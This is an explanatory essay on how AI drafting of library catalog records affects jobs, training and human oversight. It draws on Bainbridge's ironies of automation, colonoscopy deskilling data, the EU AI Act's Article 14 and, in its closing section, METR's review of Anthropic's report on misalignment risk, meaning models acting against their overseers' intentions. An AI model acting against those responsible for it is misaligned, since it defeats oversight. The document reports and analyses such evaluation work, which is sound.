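AI can now do expert work that library computers could only copy and share. In a shared cataloging network, a person had to decide what each new book was about before anyone could copy the decision, so the network always needed some expert catalogers. A language model can judge what a book is about even if nobody has cataloged it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

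If AI removes mainly expert tasks, Autor and Thompson's model implies lower pay and easier entry, which should help beginners. The American payroll figures instead show beginners doing worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that AI replaces codified knowledge and makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable. Codified knowledge is what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Recent graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, so employers would have less need for them. AI's early effects would then resemble those of bookkeeping software more than those of the inventory computer. An AI model that also learned what experienced workers know could reverse the pattern.

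AI is improving much faster than library computers did. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In its November 2026 report, METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold rise in a year. By then it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, but on a newer and harder set of tasks, so the two lengths are not directly comparable. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that someone can check, so the trend may not hold for choosing subject headings, where catalogers often disagree. Most employers would also need a model to succeed more than half the time. Still, AI may give employers a large gain every few months, while shared cataloging gave libraries one large gain spread over years.

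How quickly software makes posts unnecessary affects whether employers can rely on attrition. A department of 100 people that loses five a year can shrink to 75 in five years without dismissing anyone. If new software makes 25 posts unnecessary within a year, departures cover only five. The department must find other work for the other 20 people, keep them on without enough to do, or dismiss them. Automation alone rarely forced libraries into that choice, although Wright State came close when it contracted out its cataloging and eliminated eleven posts at once.

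People who lose work to AI may also have fewer other jobs to move to than catalogers did, because AI affects many occupations at once. A cataloger in 1990 could move to the reference desk, where shared records had changed the work little. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the world's workers, and 34 per cent of those in rich countries, are in occupations with some exposure to AI. In rich countries, the most exposed occupations account for 9.6 per cent of women's jobs and 3.5 per cent of men's.

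Call centers give an early indication of what happens when the other jobs workers could take are also exposed to AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call center employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. According to Revelio, the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. On the ILO's index, general office clerks score 0.60 and call center information clerks 0.58, so some of these workers have probably moved to jobs that are just as exposed.

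Finally, with AI there may be no lower-paid group to take over the work. Support staff could take on parts of cataloging because they had written rules to follow. Written rules and examples also make a task easier for AI to learn. A manager can now give software the routine professional work that once went to an assistant, and the assistant does not get the chance to learn it. This may partly explain why young workers have lost ground, while library support staff gained it.

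Libraries still employ lower-paid support staff. They handle books, equipment and people, which is probably why the ILO rates their work as less exposed to AI than librarians' work. But they already did these tasks. Support staff who lost typing and filing work in the 1970s could move up to copying catalog records, and it is not clear what assistants could move up to now that AI can copy and correct those records.

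## Who can oversee automated work

If assistants stop learning cataloging by copying records, and AI drafts the records that beginners once wrote, libraries could eventually run short of people who can tell a good record from a bad one. Meaningful oversight requires knowledge, time, information and authority. Each change in how libraries cataloged shifted at least one of these from one group to another.

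### The four conditions in libraries

| | Knowledge | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | A reviser who had done the same work | Part of her job | The card, and the book if she fetched it | The reviser |
| Shared network | Catalogers in many libraries | Each library pays, though others benefit | The record, its maker's code and the book | At first OCLC, later its members too |
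| Vendor contract | The contractor, and the library if it keeps a cataloger | Whatever the library sets aside for spot checks | The record and the book, but not how the contractor worked | The library, within the contract |
| AI drafts | Catalogers who learned without AI | Depends on how much of the saving managers keep | The draft and the book, perhaps with a confidence score | The cataloger, if managers let her reject drafts |

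Before automation, one person could meet all four conditions. Catalogers in the shared networks had the knowledge long before they had the authority. A library that contracts out its cataloging may lose the knowledge even if it keeps the authority, and its threat to switch companies may have little effect because there are few left to choose from.

AI drafts change the work of reviewing catalog records. In the ebook workflow that the Library of Congress mapped for its AI experiment, established catalogers review their own records, and a mentor or supervisor reviews trainees' records. A cataloger checking her own record has already read the book's introduction or summary and looked at how colleagues cataloged similar works. If AI writes the draft, she has to do that work to check it, or approve headings for a book she knows little about. A mentor also learns less about the ability of a trainee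 who starts from an AI draft, because a correct heading no longer shows that the trainee could have chosen it herself.

Authority can shrink as well. MEDLINE's reviewers, for example, may remove terms that are clearly wrong but generally may not add missing ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers automate whatever they can in an industrial plant and leave the operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice the operator needs for both tasks.

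An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, and people build it mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of running plants by hand, experience their successors would not have.

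Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

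Only part of the argument applies to cataloging. A doubtful catalog record can wait until tomorrow, while some plant failures give an operator only a few seconds to respond. A reviewer who finds a serious error in every tenth draft is also less likely to stop paying attention than someone waiting for an alarm that comes once a year. The point about losing practice applies much better. Indiana's support staff learned to choose subject headings by doing the work themselves, and people who only click "accept" seem unlikely to learn the same skill.

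One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A library could do the same by giving each cataloger one book in twenty without an AI draft. In the earlier invented example, an original record took two hours and a properly checked AI draft took 65 minutes, so the practice would add only about 4 per cent to the department's hours. Bainbridge also wanted computers to make decisions in a way and at a speed that operators could follow, even if other methods were technically more efficient. A neural network such as MEDLINE's does not meet that standard, but a screen that shows how catalogers treated similar books at least gives the reviewer precedents to reason from.

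### Doctors with the AI switched off

People over-rely on a machine when they accept its mistakes or search less carefully because it is running. Skill loss is a separate problem that appears when they have to work without it. Checking a machine can also make performance worse, even without over-reliance or skill loss. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. MEDLINE's indexers had much the same problem with their early lists of suggested terms.

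The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors worked without it in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

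| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients who had at least one adenoma detected without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower than before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

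Budzyń and colleagues list many reasons for caution, and one is particularly serious. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas in ways that age and sex do not capture. Doctors using AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had found without it a few months earlier, which also suggests that something besides their unaided skill had changed. But that difference was not statistically significant, and doctors who had come to depend on the software might have searched less carefully even when it was on.

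Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Some of that drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They averaged about 39 AI-assisted examinations each, not counting each centre's first hundred examinations after the change. That seems too few to erase decades of training, but enough to change how they pay attention. The researchers suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and a mammography experiment that they interpret as showing that people were worse at detection when they expected a computer's help. A lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would harm the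 patient just as much at the time.

Other colonoscopy research is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. Software that points out growths a doctor has missed could plausibly teach the doctor as well as distract them. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. A library could run an inexpensive version by turning off subject suggestions for randomly chosen books and having an expert judge the headings without knowing which were assigned with suggestions on.

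### What libraries lost when catalogers left

Libraries have already seen oversight change when experts leave and nobody replaces them. OCLC Research brought together managers of cataloging and metadata departments at research libraries to discuss staff turnover. Smith-Yoshimura (2019), in *Stewardship of professional FTEs in metadata work and turnover*, reports that when a professional left, managers ran a serious risk of failing to persuade administrators to keep the post. The risk was greatest if the person had mostly done traditional work such as original cataloging.

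The managers said their departments had lost language skills and the capacity for original cataloging. Books took longer to process, more of them got only minimal records, and some work did not get done. The remaining staff had less time for authority control and training. The lost training time matters most for oversight, because a department that cannot train people will have fewer reviewers later.

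Many libraries responded by buying more books that came with catalog records, or by outsourcing cataloging they no longer had the staff to do. They were therefore accepting more outside work while becoming less able to judge it. Programming made up for some of the loss, since a person who can write scripts can repair thousands of records at once. The managers had found it easier to teach librarians to program than to teach IT specialists how catalogers think. That is a reason to keep catalogers even where software does most of the correcting.

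Smith-Yoshimura summarises a discussion and gives almost no figures. The managers also had an interest in defending their departments' posts. But they had to deal with the backlogs themselves, and their account is consistent with the staffing records of large research libraries, which for decades hired too few catalogers to replace those who left.

### Checking 10,000 drafts

Even a library with good reviewers has to decide how many drafts they should check. In an invented example, AI drafts 10,000 records, and 1,000 of them contain a serious error. A reviewer takes 5 minutes per draft and catches 80 per cent of the errors in the drafts she checks.

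| | All drafts | Random 5% | The 20% the AI is least sure of |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drafts reviewed | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hours | 833 | 42 | 167 |
| Errors corrected | 800 | 40 | 480 |
| Errors left | 200 | 960 | 520 |

The last column assumes that the AI's confidence scores are good enough to place 600 of the 1,000 errors in the least certain fifth.

Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to clean up a catalog. It corrects about one error per hour of work, the same as a full review, so the library saves 791 hours only by leaving 760 more errors in place. The 80 per cent catch rate may also be too high. Beall and Kafadar found that libraries had corrected 35.8 per cent of typing errors in the records they copied. At that rate, a full review would leave about 640 errors.

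Sampling is useful for measuring quality. The 40 errors in the sample would put the error rate at 8 per cent, give or take 2.4 percentage points. This estimate is too low because the reviewer missed some errors. A second expert could recheck part of the sample to estimate how many. The library could then decide whether to accept the batch, send it back to the vendor or review all of it.

For some batches, it makes sense to check only a sample. If the sampled errors share a cause, such as headings in the wrong MARC field, a program can fix them throughout the batch, and 42 hours spent reading the sample may remove more errors than 833 hours spent reading every record. If serious errors are very rare, say 10 in 10,000 records, a full review takes over a hundred hours for each one it catches. Catalogers could instead use the 791 hours saved by sampling to write nearly 400 original records at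 two hours each, perhaps for books in languages that the AI handles badly. A library with no records for those books might reasonably accept some bad headings elsewhere.

A full review is easier to justify when one error can do serious harm and nobody is likely to notice it later. A reader who finds a misspelt title can report it, but a medical researcher whose search misses a study usually won't know that anything is missing.

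In this example, the best use of an hour is to review the drafts with the lowest confidence scores, as long as those scores are reliable. If the AI got a whole subject wrong but gave those drafts high scores, nobody would review them. The library would therefore still need to check a small random sample of the other drafts.

### Whether better systems need less checking

Checking every draft makes less sense as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find and reviewers also introduce some. Suppose reviewers spoil 2 per cent of the good drafts they read by replacing a sound heading with a worse one. If 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts contain errors, a full review corrects 800 and adds 180. If only 100 do, it corrects 80 and adds 198, so after 833 hours of review the catalog has 118 more errors than before. The danger is real, because MEDLINE's newer software already mislabels studies of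 people as animal studies less often than human indexers did. OCLC's rule against changing matters of judgement limits the same kind of damage.

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. If a system's error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, but the library uses the time saved to process ten times as many drafts, it ends up with as many errors as before. Those errors are also likely to be harder to spot. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves.

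An error in indexing software can also spread further than one indexer's misunderstanding of a term, because it affects every article the program handles until somebody notices, not only the articles one person indexes.

A second AI could do much of the checking. It would not get bored, and it could compare every heading with the official list and the text of the book. But if it had been trained on the same catalog records as the first, it might miss some of the first one's errors. Bainbridge had already raised this problem with automatic alarms when she asked who would notice that the alarm had stopped working.

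On balance, better systems justify fewer routine checks of individual records, but libraries still need people who can judge a record without the system's help. Without them, a library would have no independent way to tell whether its system had improved or later got worse. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice. On that view, a library would be wrong to cut its training budget because its AI rarely fails.

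### The European Union's rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in areas such as hiring and policing as high-risk. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

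The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. The later date will probably apply to software that helps doctors find polyps. The Act will cover most systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

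Article 14 deals directly with information and authority but is weaker on knowledge. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide by compliance specialists. But Article 14 does not oblige employers to let overseers practise the work without AI, and an overseer's judgement can fade even if she is fully aware of automation bias. The July regulation also softened a more general duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

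Article 14 does not mention how much time an overseer should have, so an employer could give one person a stop button and a thousand decisions to review each day. Its strictest provision covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement. A tool that drafts catalog records is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so libraries will have to set their own rules for checking it.

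### Outside reviewers

A library can check an AI draft against the book itself, but people outside an AI company usually have no comparable way to check its safety claims and have to ask the company. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for METR, the independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

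The reviewers were knowledgeable, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they kept all their conclusions. Their criticism makes it hard to believe that Anthropic controlled the result, but readers had to trust the company not to interfere.

Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The first results show that reviewers can still see important evidence that the public cannot. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*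 (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.
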